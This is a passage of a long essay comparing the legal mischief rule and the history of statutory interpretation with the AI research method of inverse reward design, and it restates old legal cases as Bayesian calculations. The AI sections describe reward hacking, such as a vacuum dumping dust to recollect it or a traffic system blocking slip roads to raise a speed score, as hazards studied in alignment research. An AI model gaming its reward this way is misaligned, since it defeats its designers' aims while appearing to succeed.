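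Scalia later treated this as a conclusive answer to anyone who would limit general words to the narrow objective their authors had in mind. Bray agrees that statutes can go further than the mischief but denies that judges should therefore ignore it. Scalia's observation might only mean that other considerations sometimes outweigh the mischief, which Bray can accept, or that judges should turn to it only when a text is ambiguous, which still leaves it a role. Scalia needed the stronger claim that the mischief never matters, and according to Bray he gave no argument for it.

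*United States v. Wiltberger* (1820) shows how a judge can take the mischief seriously and still decide against following it. A federal statute punished manslaughter on the high seas, and the defendant had committed his crime on an American ship in a Chinese river. The killing was just as bad there, but Marshall refused to extend the statute because it was penal and because another section mentioned rivers as well as the high seas, which supported a narrower reading.

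Scalia's own phrase also makes the mischief relevant, because a judge cannot tell whether an evil is "reasonably comparable" to the principal one without knowing what the principal one was. Coke's definition of equity called for a similar comparison. But Coke allowed judges to go outside the words, whereas Title VII's words already covered Oncale's case and the argument was about whether to narrow them.

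Scalia also had a practical objection. He preferred clear rules, and thought that reading a text in light of its mischief would leave people unsure how far it went. Bray concedes that the boundary becomes fuzzier, but argues that the result is often easier to predict. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A rule that counted everyone who had ever drawn a bow across a string as a "violinist" would have a sharp boundary, but it would surprise most people who read the word. Scalia did not always exclude the mischief from his own readings. In a 2003 case, he interpreted a 1967 election statute partly by recalling that Congress had been concerned at the time about courts drawing up electoral plans, which he called historical context.

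### One mischief, several descriptions

The mischief rule has a deeper problem, which better historical research cannot remove. A judge can describe the same mischief narrowly or broadly, and his description affects how far the statute reaches. Suppose a judge in 1400 knows everything about the Act of 1378. If he describes the mischief as the warden of the Fleet letting debtors wander about the country, the Act concerns one prison. If he describes it as gaolers letting debtors out, the reason for the Act covers every gaoler who holds debtors. If he describes it as creditors not getting their money, he could use the Act against a cousin who hides a debtor. All three descriptions are true, and the same evidence supports them.

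A judge can narrow the choice by looking at the remedy, as the barons did in Heydon's Case. He could look for the narrowest description that explains everything in the statute. For the Act of 1378 this favours the description limited to the Fleet, because of the clause about transfers from stricter prisons. But the test is only a presumption, because legislators often write a broad law to avoid having to pass another the following year, and the narrowest description would then defeat their purpose.

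Textualists have another answer, which is to apply a law as generally as the legislature wrote it. Eyer (2026), in *Textualism as an Equality Practice?*, argues that this can protect unpopular people. Lawyers have often argued that a legislature cannot have intended a broad rights law to cover some marginalised group, and wealthy litigants have argued that it obviously did not intend a burden to fall on them. In *Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998), the Supreme Court followed the text and held that a law against disability discrimination protected prisoners, who are not the first people such a law brings to mind.

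This is a serious objection to any method that makes exceptions for cases the makers did not have in view. Prisoners had an interest in the promise as Congress wrote it, whether or not any legislator had pictured them. However, Eyer limits her claim to the stricter forms of textualism, and accepts that they leave some statutes ambiguous. Those forms also provide no way to handle a general word that goes much further than anyone wants. For example, "animal" in the Tennessee statute is a very general word, but nobody argued that trains had to stop for worms.

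### English law since the nineteenth century

English judges continued to cite Heydon's Case in the nineteenth century but became wary of equity. In 1827 Lord Tenterden, the chief justice, said it was safer to follow the plain words, even where Parliament might have provided for other cases if it had thought of them. Lord Esher went further in 1892, saying that judges had to follow clear words even if they led to "a manifest absurdity". The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission give an extreme example from 1868. A statute made it an offence to impersonate "any person entitled to vote", and a court held that it did not cover impersonating a dead voter, presumably because the dead are not entitled to vote.

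The best-known modern attack on filling gaps came in *Magor and St Mellons v Newport* (1952), a dispute between local councils. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning had argued that judges should discover Parliament's intention and carry it out by filling gaps in the enactment. In the House of Lords, Lord Simonds called this "a naked usurpation of the legislative function". Baker thinks judges still remember the rebuke. But Simonds was not a strict literalist. In a 1957 case he stressed that a judge should read words in context before deciding that they are unambiguous.

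In 1969 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found the mischief rule "somewhat more satisfactory" than its rivals, but they had several complaints. The version in Heydon's Case does not make clear how much attention a judge should pay to the actual words, which the public has to rely on. It treats statutes as repairs to the common law, although many modern Acts start afresh. It also reflects a balance between government, Parliament and public that the commissioners thought people would no longer accept. They preferred to speak of "general legislative purpose". They added that telling judges to consider a statute's policy might achieve little, because the courts' own rules excluded much of the material that could show what the statute was for.

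The old rule survived their advice. Baker reports that a leading textbook, *Bennion on Statutory Interpretation*, still treated it as the governing principle in 2017, and he lists *Royal College of Nursing v DHSS* (1980) as a case that applied it. The Abortion Act of 1967 made an abortion lawful, on certain conditions, when "a registered medical practitioner" terminated the pregnancy. In 1967 this normally meant that a doctor operated. Hospitals later began using a drug treatment in which a doctor started the procedure and prescribed the drugs, but nurses carried out much of the rest over many hours. The nurses' professional body wanted to know whether its members were breaking the law.

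The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the treatment was lawful as long as a doctor remained in charge of it. Lord Diplock, in the majority, reasoned that Parliament had wanted to clarify the law and ensure that abortions were carried out with proper skill and in hygienic conditions. The drug treatment met those aims. Lord Wilberforce, dissenting, agreed that an old Act could cover a new situation of the same kind as the one Parliament had addressed, but urged caution with this Act because its subject was so controversial.

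Nobody could have remembered what Parliament in 1967 intended for a treatment that doctors had not yet adopted. Knowing the mischief helped the majority more. If the trouble was dangerous abortions by unqualified people, trained nurses working under a doctor were not part of it. Wilberforce's caution resembles Manning's point about bargains, since members of Parliament who disliked abortion may have insisted on the reference to doctors. The case also goes against Bray's expectation that the mischief rule usually narrows a statute as it ages. Here the rule narrowed the statute only in the sense that the judges refused to let an old restriction block a new practice that did not cause the old harm.

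More recent judges consider both context and mischief, but within limits. Lord Neuberger said in the Supreme Court in 2014 that having to take them into account did not entitle a court to "a free-wheeling view" of Parliament's intention. In April 2025, in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, the same court decided what "woman" and "sex" meant in the Equality Act 2010. The judges read the words in light of their context and the provisions' purpose. They traced the Act's history back to the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, and tested the competing readings against other parts of the Act, such as its rules on pregnancy and maternity. They held unanimously that the words referred to biological sex, even where a person had a certificate recognising a different gender. Most of the context they used was other legislation, which a textualist could also have consulted.

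### American law since *Bostock*

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to rejecting the mischief rule in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). The Court had to decide whether an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates "because of" sex under Title VII. In one of the cases before it, the lower court had said yes, but Judge Gerard Lynch had dissented, relying on the political and social history of 1964 to identify the problem Congress was addressing.

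Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that Title VII did cover these employees. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who was attracted to men, has treated him differently because of his sex. Gorsuch thought it irrelevant that Congress probably had not expected this result in 1964, because "only the words on the page constitute the law". If he had considered the mischief, the answer would have been less certain, because it would have depended on how he described that mischief. He would have had a reason to exclude sexual orientation if the mischief was employers shutting women out of good jobs, but a reason to include it if the mischief was employers making a worker's sex matter.

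The dissenting judges argued mostly about language. *Faces of Formalism* recounts one of their objections, that no reader in 1964 would have given the statute this meaning. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that judges should look for the ordinary meaning of a whole phrase, not combine the literal meanings of its words. Bray finds that neither dissent clearly relied on the problem behind Title VII, though both mentioned it in passing, and that all three opinions cited Scalia's remark in *Oncale* with apparent approval.

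Textualism remains dominant at the Court, where a majority of the current members call themselves textualists, according to Eyer. Basile describes a continuing disagreement among textualists and their critics over whether the law is written mainly for the public or in a technical language for lawyers. The disagreement affects the mischief rule because the public may know why a law was passed without knowing how lawyers usually read its terms. The Court has also kept some older limits on evidence of the mischief. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), about the right to bear arms, Scalia cited Dwarris and Sedgwick for the rule that a preamble can resolve an ambiguity but cannot limit or expand the operative words, which is a smaller role than Dyer gave preambles.

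The Court has been less strict in practice than in theory. It used the mischief in *Bond* and in a 2013 decision on the adoption of Native American children, and the legal scholar Anita Krishnakumar found that under Chief Justice Roberts it was relying on the mischief increasingly often. A lawyer invoking the rule there can cite these cases, but an opponent is likely to quote *Bostock*.

The states are freer to choose their own methods. Besides the Georgia and Pennsylvania provisions, Bray cites one from New York under which courts should construe an act "so as to suppress the evil and advance the remedy", which is nearly Coke's language. Judges elsewhere disagree about the rule. In a 2019 Michigan case, one state supreme court justice considered the mischief as part of a statute's historical context, while two others rejected the rule, one because he equated the mischief with purpose.

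Codifying the rule may not change much. New Zealand's parliament had instructed judges since 1888 to give every Act the "fair, large, and liberal" interpretation that would best achieve its object. In 1963 Denzil Ward, the country's law draftsman, complained that the courts had paid little attention to this instruction for seventy-five years. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission suggested that this was because an instruction to read generously does not help a judge find out whether the legislature wanted a broad rule or a narrow one, and because the provision gave no guidance on where to look for the mischief.

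## Inverse reward design: how the inference works

New Zealand's judges were instructed to carry out Parliament's object but had no method for working out what it was. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a computer science paper, proposes a calculation that a robot could use to work out what the designer of a reward function wanted. The paper does not mention statutes, but in a comparison the reward function corresponds to the enacted words, the designer's wishes to the makers' intent, and the conditions the designer had in view to the circumstances behind an Act.

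### A reward written for familiar ground

A reward function assigns points to each situation, and the AI system looks for the behaviour that will earn the most points. An engineer can therefore set it a task without specifying every movement.

In the paper's main example, an engineer named Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target outdoors. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thought about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. If the robot recognises terrain with software that has only processed grass and dirt, lava may get an arbitrary score. Either way, when the robot comes to a patch of lava, it may drive into it.

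The proxy reward is the formula Alice wrote. The true reward would express everything she wants, including that the robot stay out of lava. The training environment is the set of situations she had in mind when she wrote the proxy, here the lawns and paths.

The lava is an example of a negative side effect, which happens when a designer leaves out something that matters. King Midas made the same mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family. A proxy can also fail through reward hacking, where the system earns points in a way that defeats the designer's aim. A vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust might throw the dust back out to collect more.

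Alice cannot list every disaster in advance, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot treat her proxy as evidence of the true reward. There was no lava in the training environment, so a proxy with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving there as the one she wrote. Her leaving out the penalty is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

### Working back from the proxy

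The paper describes each trajectory, or route the robot might take, by a list of features, such as the number of squares of grass, dirt and lava it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights, $w$, which gives the points for each feature. A trajectory $\xi$ with features $\phi(\xi)$ scores $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The proxy's weights are $\tilde w$, the true weights are $w^*$, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment.

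Alice is fallible, so the paper does not assume that she finds the best possible proxy. It assumes that she is more likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well on the true reward:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

The left side is the probability that Alice writes the proxy $\tilde w$ when her true weights are $w^*$. On the right, $\pi$ is her prediction of which trajectories the robot will follow under that proxy, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average true score of those trajectories. The exponential function, $\exp$, makes the probability rise steeply with that average. $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is. If it is zero, she picks proxies at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks one of the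 best. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and the values on the right still need scaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

The robot knows the proxy and needs the true weights, so it has to reverse this formula. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives:

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

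Here $w$ is a candidate for the true weights, and the prior $P(w)$ is its probability before the robot takes the proxy into account. The vector $\tilde\phi$ contains the average features of the robot's trajectories under the proxy in the training environment. The normalising term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums $\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)$ over every proxy that Alice could have written, with $\tilde\phi$ recomputed for each one.

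A small invented case shows what the formula does. In the training environment, the robot can reach the target over six squares of dirt or by a shortcut over four squares of grass. Alice can write only two proxies, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot over the dirt. The robot considers four possible true rewards and gives each a prior probability of 25%. With $\beta$ set at 1, the results are:

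| Points per square (dirt, grass, lava) | Score of dirt route | Score of grass route | Chance that Alice writes the dirt proxy | Probability once she has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, 0 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 44% |
| −1, −2, −3 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 44% |
| −1, −1, 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% | 6% |
| −1, −1, −3 | −6 | −4 | 12% | 6% |

The probability that Alice minds grass more than dirt has risen from 50% to 88%. The probability that she objects to lava is still 50%, because neither route crossed any. If the designer were better, with $\beta = 5$, the first probability would be over 99.9%, but the second would still be 50%.

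### The normalising term

The normalising term makes the robot consider what else Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with ordinary speech. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually means that not all of them are, because otherwise they would have said "all".

Without the normalising term, the robot would favour any candidate that assigns a lot of points. Suppose a fifth candidate matched the first one in the table but added 100 points to both routes. Its score for the dirt route would be enormous, even though the extra points gave Alice no reason to prefer either proxy. The normalising term increases by the same factor, so the extra points cancel out and the fifth candidate is exactly as probable as the first.

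The sum is easy with two proxies, but real weights can take any value, so there are infinitely many proxies. The robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave. The paper therefore tries two approximations, one of which adds up the results for a limited sample of proxies.

The other method borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. A better designer therefore counts as having given more demonstrations. The normalising term now adds up scores over possible trajectories, which avoids planning for every alternative proxy. The proxy matters only through the behaviour it produces in the training environment.

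### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to choose how to act when a range of reward functions could be the true one. Maximising the average reward across them is the simplest option, but it ignores the uncertainty because it is the same as planning with a single reward function that has the average weights.

Suppose Alice's robot reaches new terrain where it can cross either six squares of dirt or three squares of lava. If it takes her proxy literally, it would lose no points on the lava, so it drives into it. If it averages over the four candidates, it would lose 4.5 points on the lava and 6 on the dirt, so it still drives into the lava. But if it assumes the worst about each route, it would lose 9 points on the lava, so it takes the dirt.

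Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this third, risk-averse approach. The robot draws a sample of weights from its distribution and chooses the trajectory that does best under the worst weights in the sample. It can pick the worst weights once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{w}\, w^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's situation at step $t$, and $\min$ picks the lowest score that any sampled set of weights gives that situation. "Inverse Reward Design" reports that this step-by-step version is much more robust. It suggests this is because the sample needs only one set of weights that is harsh on lava and another that is harsh on any other doubtful terrain, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single set that is harsh on all of them.

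Worst-case planning can go wrong because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. If an engineer happens to describe one of two actions with features that are all zero, that action scores zero under every set of weights. The other action will then lose unless every set in the sample prefers it, so the robot's choice would depend on how the engineer had set up the features. *Inverse Reward Design* avoids this by measuring rewards against a reference point, and compares three options. The best was the average features from the training environment, which makes the robot fall back on the sort of behaviour Alice had expected. The paper suggests that this may have worked well because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

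### The Lavaland experiments

The paper tests the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The paper compares how often robots entered lava when they used either approximation of the normalising term with how often a robot did so when it took the proxy literally.

In the two simpler experiments, the robot received ready-made terrain labels and randomly chosen proxies. One tested side effects and worked much like the example above. The other tested reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took the proxy literally might head for the lava as if it were the target. A robot using inverse reward design had no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so worst-case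 planning sent it to a target that both sensors recognised.

The two harder experiments had no label for lava. Each square produced fifty numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain, and the proxy gave 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version used a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. The other used a classifier that sorted every square into one of the three before scoring it, so it labelled any lava square as target, dirt or grass.

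Inverse reward design reduced both side effects and reward hacking in the simpler experiments, and the results with the linear formula were similar. The version with the classifier was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The paper shows the rates in bar charts and discusses them only in general terms.

The experiments show that the inference can find gaps in a proxy even when nobody has labelled them. But the experiments favour a cautious robot, because the only new terrain was lava, which was always bad. The authors concede that the same planning would also keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. They expected the robot to do better if it asked the designer about what was unclear.

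### Getting more evidence from the designer

Two papers from 2018 propose ways to get more information from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) imagine Alice setting up an assistant to buy flights. She would pay five dollars to avoid a stopover and three to avoid flying overnight. The assistant first picks a six-dollar flight with a stopover, so she adds a penalty for stops. It then picks the seven-dollar nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks the job is done, but she has forgotten about overnight flights. Inverse reward design cannot be used to infer how much she minds them, because her proxy is evidence only that the nonstop flight was the best one available.

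The proposed solution is to ask Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead to a six-dollar overnight flight and the other to an eight-dollar daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice shows how she weighs price against sleep. The assistant asks the question it expects to be most informative. The normalising term becomes easy to compute because it covers only the few options in the question.

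In simulations, asking the designer small questions led to better results in new environments than the original method after as few as five answers. The simulated designer answered according to the same formula that the inference assumed, so real people's answers might be less helpful. The comparison also used average rewards rather than worst-case planning, so it shows that asking questions improves the inference but not that it works better than planning cautiously.

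*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy reward for each training environment. The program treats each proxy as independent evidence about the same true reward and multiplies the probabilities. The designer therefore doesn't have to adjust a single formula that keeps breaking in one environment when she fixes it in another.

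They tested this with people, first in a grid world and then with a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects. On average, designing separate proxies took 51.4% less time than designing a single joint one and led to 69.8% less regret, which is the gap between the robot's true score and the best possible score. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. In the grid world, the thirty participants saw the target route and adjusted sliders to match it, so that study tested how well people could express a goal they were given, rather than one of their own.

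### Assumptions and later criticism

The original model assumes a single designer with one true reward, so it can't represent several designers who disagree. It also assumes that the robot knows which environment she had in mind, and that her proxy works nearly as well there as any she could have written. It treats her mistakes as random, although real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Finally, the candidate rewards must include the true one or something close to it. If Lavaland's features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no set of weights would express what Alice wanted.

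Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, object to the assumption that the proxy works well in training. They point out that a designer who wants traffic to flow might reward a high average speed, and the system might then block the slip roads to keep cars off the motorway. If that happened in training, inverse reward design would treat the blocked roads as evidence of what the designer wanted. Their method instead learns a correction to the proxy from people's comparisons of the system's behaviour with that of a safe reference system. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this worked better than learning a reward function from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons.

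The designer may also be wrong about the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, imagine a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches but has mixed up which switch is which. They argue that no single reward function can give the right result both in the environment the supervisor imagines and in the real one, and that this rules out inverse reward design. Their example seems to depend on giving points for pressing a switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give points for the state the robot reaches, so a reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there.

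Inverse reward design requires knowing how the designer believed the environment worked, which may be hard to discover. Suppose the supervisor in the example writes a proxy that rewards pressing the left switch because she wrongly thinks it leads to safety. A robot that knows about her mistake can infer that she wants the safe state, but one that assumes she understood the switches will infer that she wants the unsafe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan also report that inverse reward design violated the designer's expectations in almost all of their test problems, but they used a simplified version that skipped the probability calculation, so this is weak evidence against the full method.

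Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) credit inverse reward design with showing that context matters. Their paper, *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, addresses the related problem of users who leave a goal unstated because they assume it will be met anyway. For example, a tourist who does not know that a city has a metro asks for a route to an art museum. She expects to walk past certain landmarks, so she does not mention them. The system works out which places a user might have thought unavoidable and asks about them when it cannot include them all. On the largest grids, in three of the four simulated environments, it needed about three questions, compared with nearly twelve for asking about everything.

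Researchers have also changed the environment to get better evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* kept the training environment fixed, but *CRED* (2026) describes a way to choose environments where people's preferences reveal the most about the reward weights. For Alice, that could mean adding lava to a simulated yard and seeing which route she prefers.

The calculations are still difficult for very capable systems. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that the Bayesian inference then available was not good enough for systems advanced enough to pose a threat. Researchers now apply similar inference to language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compute a distribution over the objectives that could explain a model's outputs. They cite Hadfield-Menell's 2017 work as an example of methods that typically return a single, possibly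 overconfident estimate, but inverse reward design also produces a distribution.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises a more basic worry. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed score for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. A robot that maximises the average of its inferred rewards still maximises a fixed score. So does one that assumes the worst at each step, because the lowest score for each situation is fixed once the robot has drawn its sample. If those conditions hold, inverse reward design can make such a system safe only if the proxy, the training environment and the prior together contain enough information about what the designer wants.

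## The old method restated as an inference, with numbers

Inverse reward design draws on a text, the conditions its author had in view, and a prior idea of what the author is likely to want. A Tudor judge had all three. Describing his method as inverse reward design is a modern reconstruction, since no Tudor lawyer reasoned with probabilities and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were writing about robots. It is still useful, because a judge who tries it has to say how likely the enacted words would have been under each aim he is considering.

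### Matching the parts

| Reading a statute | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|
| The enacted words | The proxy reward |
| The old law and the mischief | The training environment |
| The intent of the makers | The true reward |
| The unnamed case | New terrain, such as lava |
| The true reason of the remedy | Which true reward would have made this proxy a sensible choice at the time |

The comparison is weakest for the training environment. Alice wrote her robot's reward function from scratch, whereas Parliament usually legislated because an existing rule had failed. The flight-booking example from Mindermann and colleagues is a closer parallel, because Alice adds a penalty for stopovers after the assistant picks a flight with one. Her first formula corresponds to the old law, the unwanted stopover to the mischief, and the penalty to the statute. Someone who knew about the first flight could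 explain the penalty much better than someone who saw only the finished formula. Coke's first two questions, about the old law and the mischief, give a judge the same advantage.

A judge makes the inference when he answers Coke's fourth question, about the true reason of the remedy. He can assume that Parliament usually chose words that would deal well with the situations it knew about, just as the robot assumes that Alice's proxy probably works well in training. He can then ask, for each aim Parliament might have had, whether these words would have been a sensible way to pursue it. He also has to consider what else Parliament could have written, because the words it chose are weak evidence for an aim that other words would have served much better. Coke's list has no separate question about alternative wordings.

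Heydon's Case fits this scheme well. The Act of 1539 cancelled a new lease if somebody already had an "estate or interest for life" in the land. Parliament might have wanted to stop every doubling of estates, or only those where the sitting tenant was a freeholder. Coke's report, in the copy on judy.legal, gives the broader aim, "to have but one single estate in being at a time". "Estate or interest" was a natural phrase for a drafter with that aim, whereas one who had the narrower aim and knew how much land was copyhold would probably have written "freehold". The words therefore favoured the Crown. Copyhold was well known in 1539, so the barons were resolving an ambiguity, not dealing with a case the Act's makers had failed to foresee.

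The court's presumption about copyhold was rather like a prior, since the judges held it before examining a particular chapter. Manwood interpreted De Donis in light of the copyholder's position in 1285, when it was enacted, much as a robot has to reason from the terrain Alice had in mind rather than the terrain in front of it.

### The imprisoned parson

Goodale v. Butler, in which a parson was absent from his parish because he was in prison, is the easiest case to put into numbers. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose Parliament had simply fined any parson who did not live in his parish. It might have wanted to punish only wilful absence, or all absence. The judge gives the first aim a prior probability of 0.8, because a fine can persuade a parson to return if he is away by choice, but not if he is in prison. He gives the second 0.2, because parishioners suffer from an absence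 whatever its cause.

He then asks how likely Parliament would have been to choose those words under each aim. Its members were thinking of parsons who chose to live elsewhere, and for such parsons the two aims lead to the same result. The two likelihoods should therefore be close, just as Alice's proxy was equally likely whether or not she minded lava. The judge might put them at 0.8 for wilful absence and 0.9 for all absence, since a Parliament concerned only with wilful absence would occasionally have added a word to make that clear. He multiplies each prior by its likelihood, and the probability that Parliament wanted to punish only wilful absence is:

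$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.64}{0.82} \approx 0.78$$

The judge should excuse the parson, but the words have hardly changed the judge's mind, since he began at 0.8. If he had begun at 0.3, he would have ended at about 0.28 and fined the prisoner. When the makers did not have a case in view, their words barely change the judge's estimate, so the accuracy of his answer depends on how well he understands the mischief.

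The real Act, passed in 1529, was more lenient to the parson. *A Letter Addressed to a Member of the House of Commons*, an anonymous pamphlet of 1802, reprints the clause, which imposed the £10 penalty if a clergyman should "absent himself wilfully" for a month at a time, or for two months in total in a year. Suppose a Parliament that wanted to punish only wilful absence would have included "wilfully" one time in five, and a Parliament that wanted to punish all absence would have included it one time in a hundred. The probability that Parliament had the first aim then rises to about 0.99. Given that wording, the court barely needed equity to excuse a prisoner, so the case is a weaker example of an exception than Baker's short account suggests.

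In this Act and later ones, Parliament also exempted particular groups, including royal chaplains and university students under forty. The list omits prisoners, but a judge can infer very little from this about whether they had to pay. A chaplain who attends the king needs an exemption because he is away from his parish by choice, while a prisoner is not and so doesn't need one. According to the pamphlet, courts accepted imprisonment as an excuse only if it was lawful and "without covin", meaning without collusion, which would rule out a parson who had arranged his own arrest. They also excused a sick clergyman who had moved for better air on his doctor's advice. Yet in one recent case, a clergyman still had to pay when he lived elsewhere in his parish while repairing the parsonage house.

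The pamphlet mainly criticized other clauses, which stopped clergymen from leasing land or buying goods to resell. In 1529 the parish clergy could not marry, and they lived largely on their own produce. By 1802 many had families, and the Act could prevent a clergyman from buying a lease to provide for his widow. The writer argued that when people apply an old statute to cases its makers never contemplated, it becomes in effect a new law, enacted "by time and chance". Something similar happens when Alice's terrain software gives lava an arbitrary score. The writer wanted Parliament to revise the Act and did not ask judges to make exceptions to it.

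### The warden of the Fleet

The same arithmetic gives a very different result for the Act of 1378, which named one gaoler but was later applied by judges to all of them. Suppose a judge starts with a probability of 0.8 that Parliament wanted to make every gaoler liable, because a creditor loses as much whichever prison the debtor leaves, and 0.2 that it wanted to control the Fleet alone. Everybody in Parliament knew there were other gaolers, so members who wanted to bind them all would rarely have named just one. The judge might put the chance of their naming only one at 0.05, or at 0.5 if drafters habitually legislated by example.

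| Drafting habit | Parliament's aim | Prior | Chance of naming only the Fleet | Prior × chance | Probability given the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General words for general rules | All gaolers | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| General words for general rules | The Fleet only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| One example for a general rule | All gaolers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| One example for a general rule | The Fleet only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

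If drafters used general words for general rules, the judge should not extend the Act unless he began about 95% sure that Parliament meant all gaolers. If they often legislated by example, the extension is reasonable. For a judge who begins 80% sure, extension becomes the better guess once the chance that drafters would name only one gaoler when they meant all of them exceeds about 23%.

The remark about the apples relies on this reasoning, since a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take it from models of conversation in which a speaker chooses words for a listener who takes them literally. A second, more sophisticated listener then infers what the speaker meant from those words.

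Much depends on how Parliament expected judges to read the Act. Naming one gaoler was a poor way to bind the rest if the drafters of 1378 expected a literal reading, but one example might have been enough if they expected judges to extend the rule to similar cases. Medieval judges treated statutes freely, which gives the second possibility some support. In one of the more precise Acts of Elizabeth's reign, naming a single gaoler would have been stronger evidence that Parliament meant only him, which agrees with Baker's guess about how Elizabethan judges would have read a new Act of this kind.

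Older statutes do not settle how people drafted in 1378. In 1285 Parliament legislated for gaolers in general, but the judges thought it had also used examples in De Donis.

Parliament may also have had a simpler reason for its silence. The recital that Alexander prints complains only about the Fleet. If no other gaoler was letting debtors out in 1378, an Act about the Fleet would have solved the whole problem, even for a Parliament that cared about creditors everywhere. The Fleet's laxity would then be little evidence of whether Parliament meant to confine the Act to that prison, since either aim could have produced the same words.

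The inference then depends on whether debtors were also leaving other prisons in the 1370s. Baker's medieval escape cases show that other gaolers lost prisoners, though losing a prisoner is different from letting him out to trade.

The judges' two other extensions of the Act, to suits by bill and to escapes against the warden's will, differ in how strongly Parliament's silence counts against them. Baker places the development of bill procedure in the King's Bench in the fifteenth century, so Parliament probably had no reason in 1378 to weigh bills against writs, and its silence about bills is weak evidence of what it intended. But prisoners have always escaped against their wardens' will. If Parliament had wanted the warden to pay for escapes he had tried to prevent, it could easily have mentioned escapes and not only prisoners he had "suffered" to leave.

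### When silence is evidence

If a statute's makers could not have foreseen a case, their silence about it is little evidence of what they wanted. Silence about a case in plain view counts against extending the statute to it, unless drafting customs explain the omission or the case was causing no trouble at the time. Baker partly anticipates this when he says that Elizabethan judges could use equity where a statute was vague or ambiguous, or where a problem had arisen that the legislator had not contemplated. The calculation also supports Owen's proposed rule of 1583 that judges could extend general words but not words confined to one person, since a drafter who names one person has usually thought about the others.

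Exceptions therefore tend to fit the model better than the boldest extensions do. People who write a general rule seldom think through everything it covers, so its breadth is weak evidence that they wanted to include every unusual case. When they name one member of a familiar group, they are more likely to have left out the rest on purpose.

The exception in Milborn's Case for highway robberies at night still fits badly. People in 1285 knew that robbers worked after dark, so a Parliament that wanted this exception would probably have written it into the statute.

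A strong enough prior can outweigh even clear words. Edelman mentions French legislation that, read literally, made it an offence to get on or off a train that was *not* moving. Suppose a judge thinks there is one chance in ten thousand that the legislators wanted this, and one in a hundred that legislators worried about moving trains would have made such a slip. Even if legislators who wanted the literal rule would have used these words nine times out of ten, the probability that they wanted it is still below 1%. Nobody would object to the correction, but by the same arithmetic a judge who is sure enough of himself can override almost any text, and the calculation doesn't test whether his confidence is justified.

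### Published comparisons

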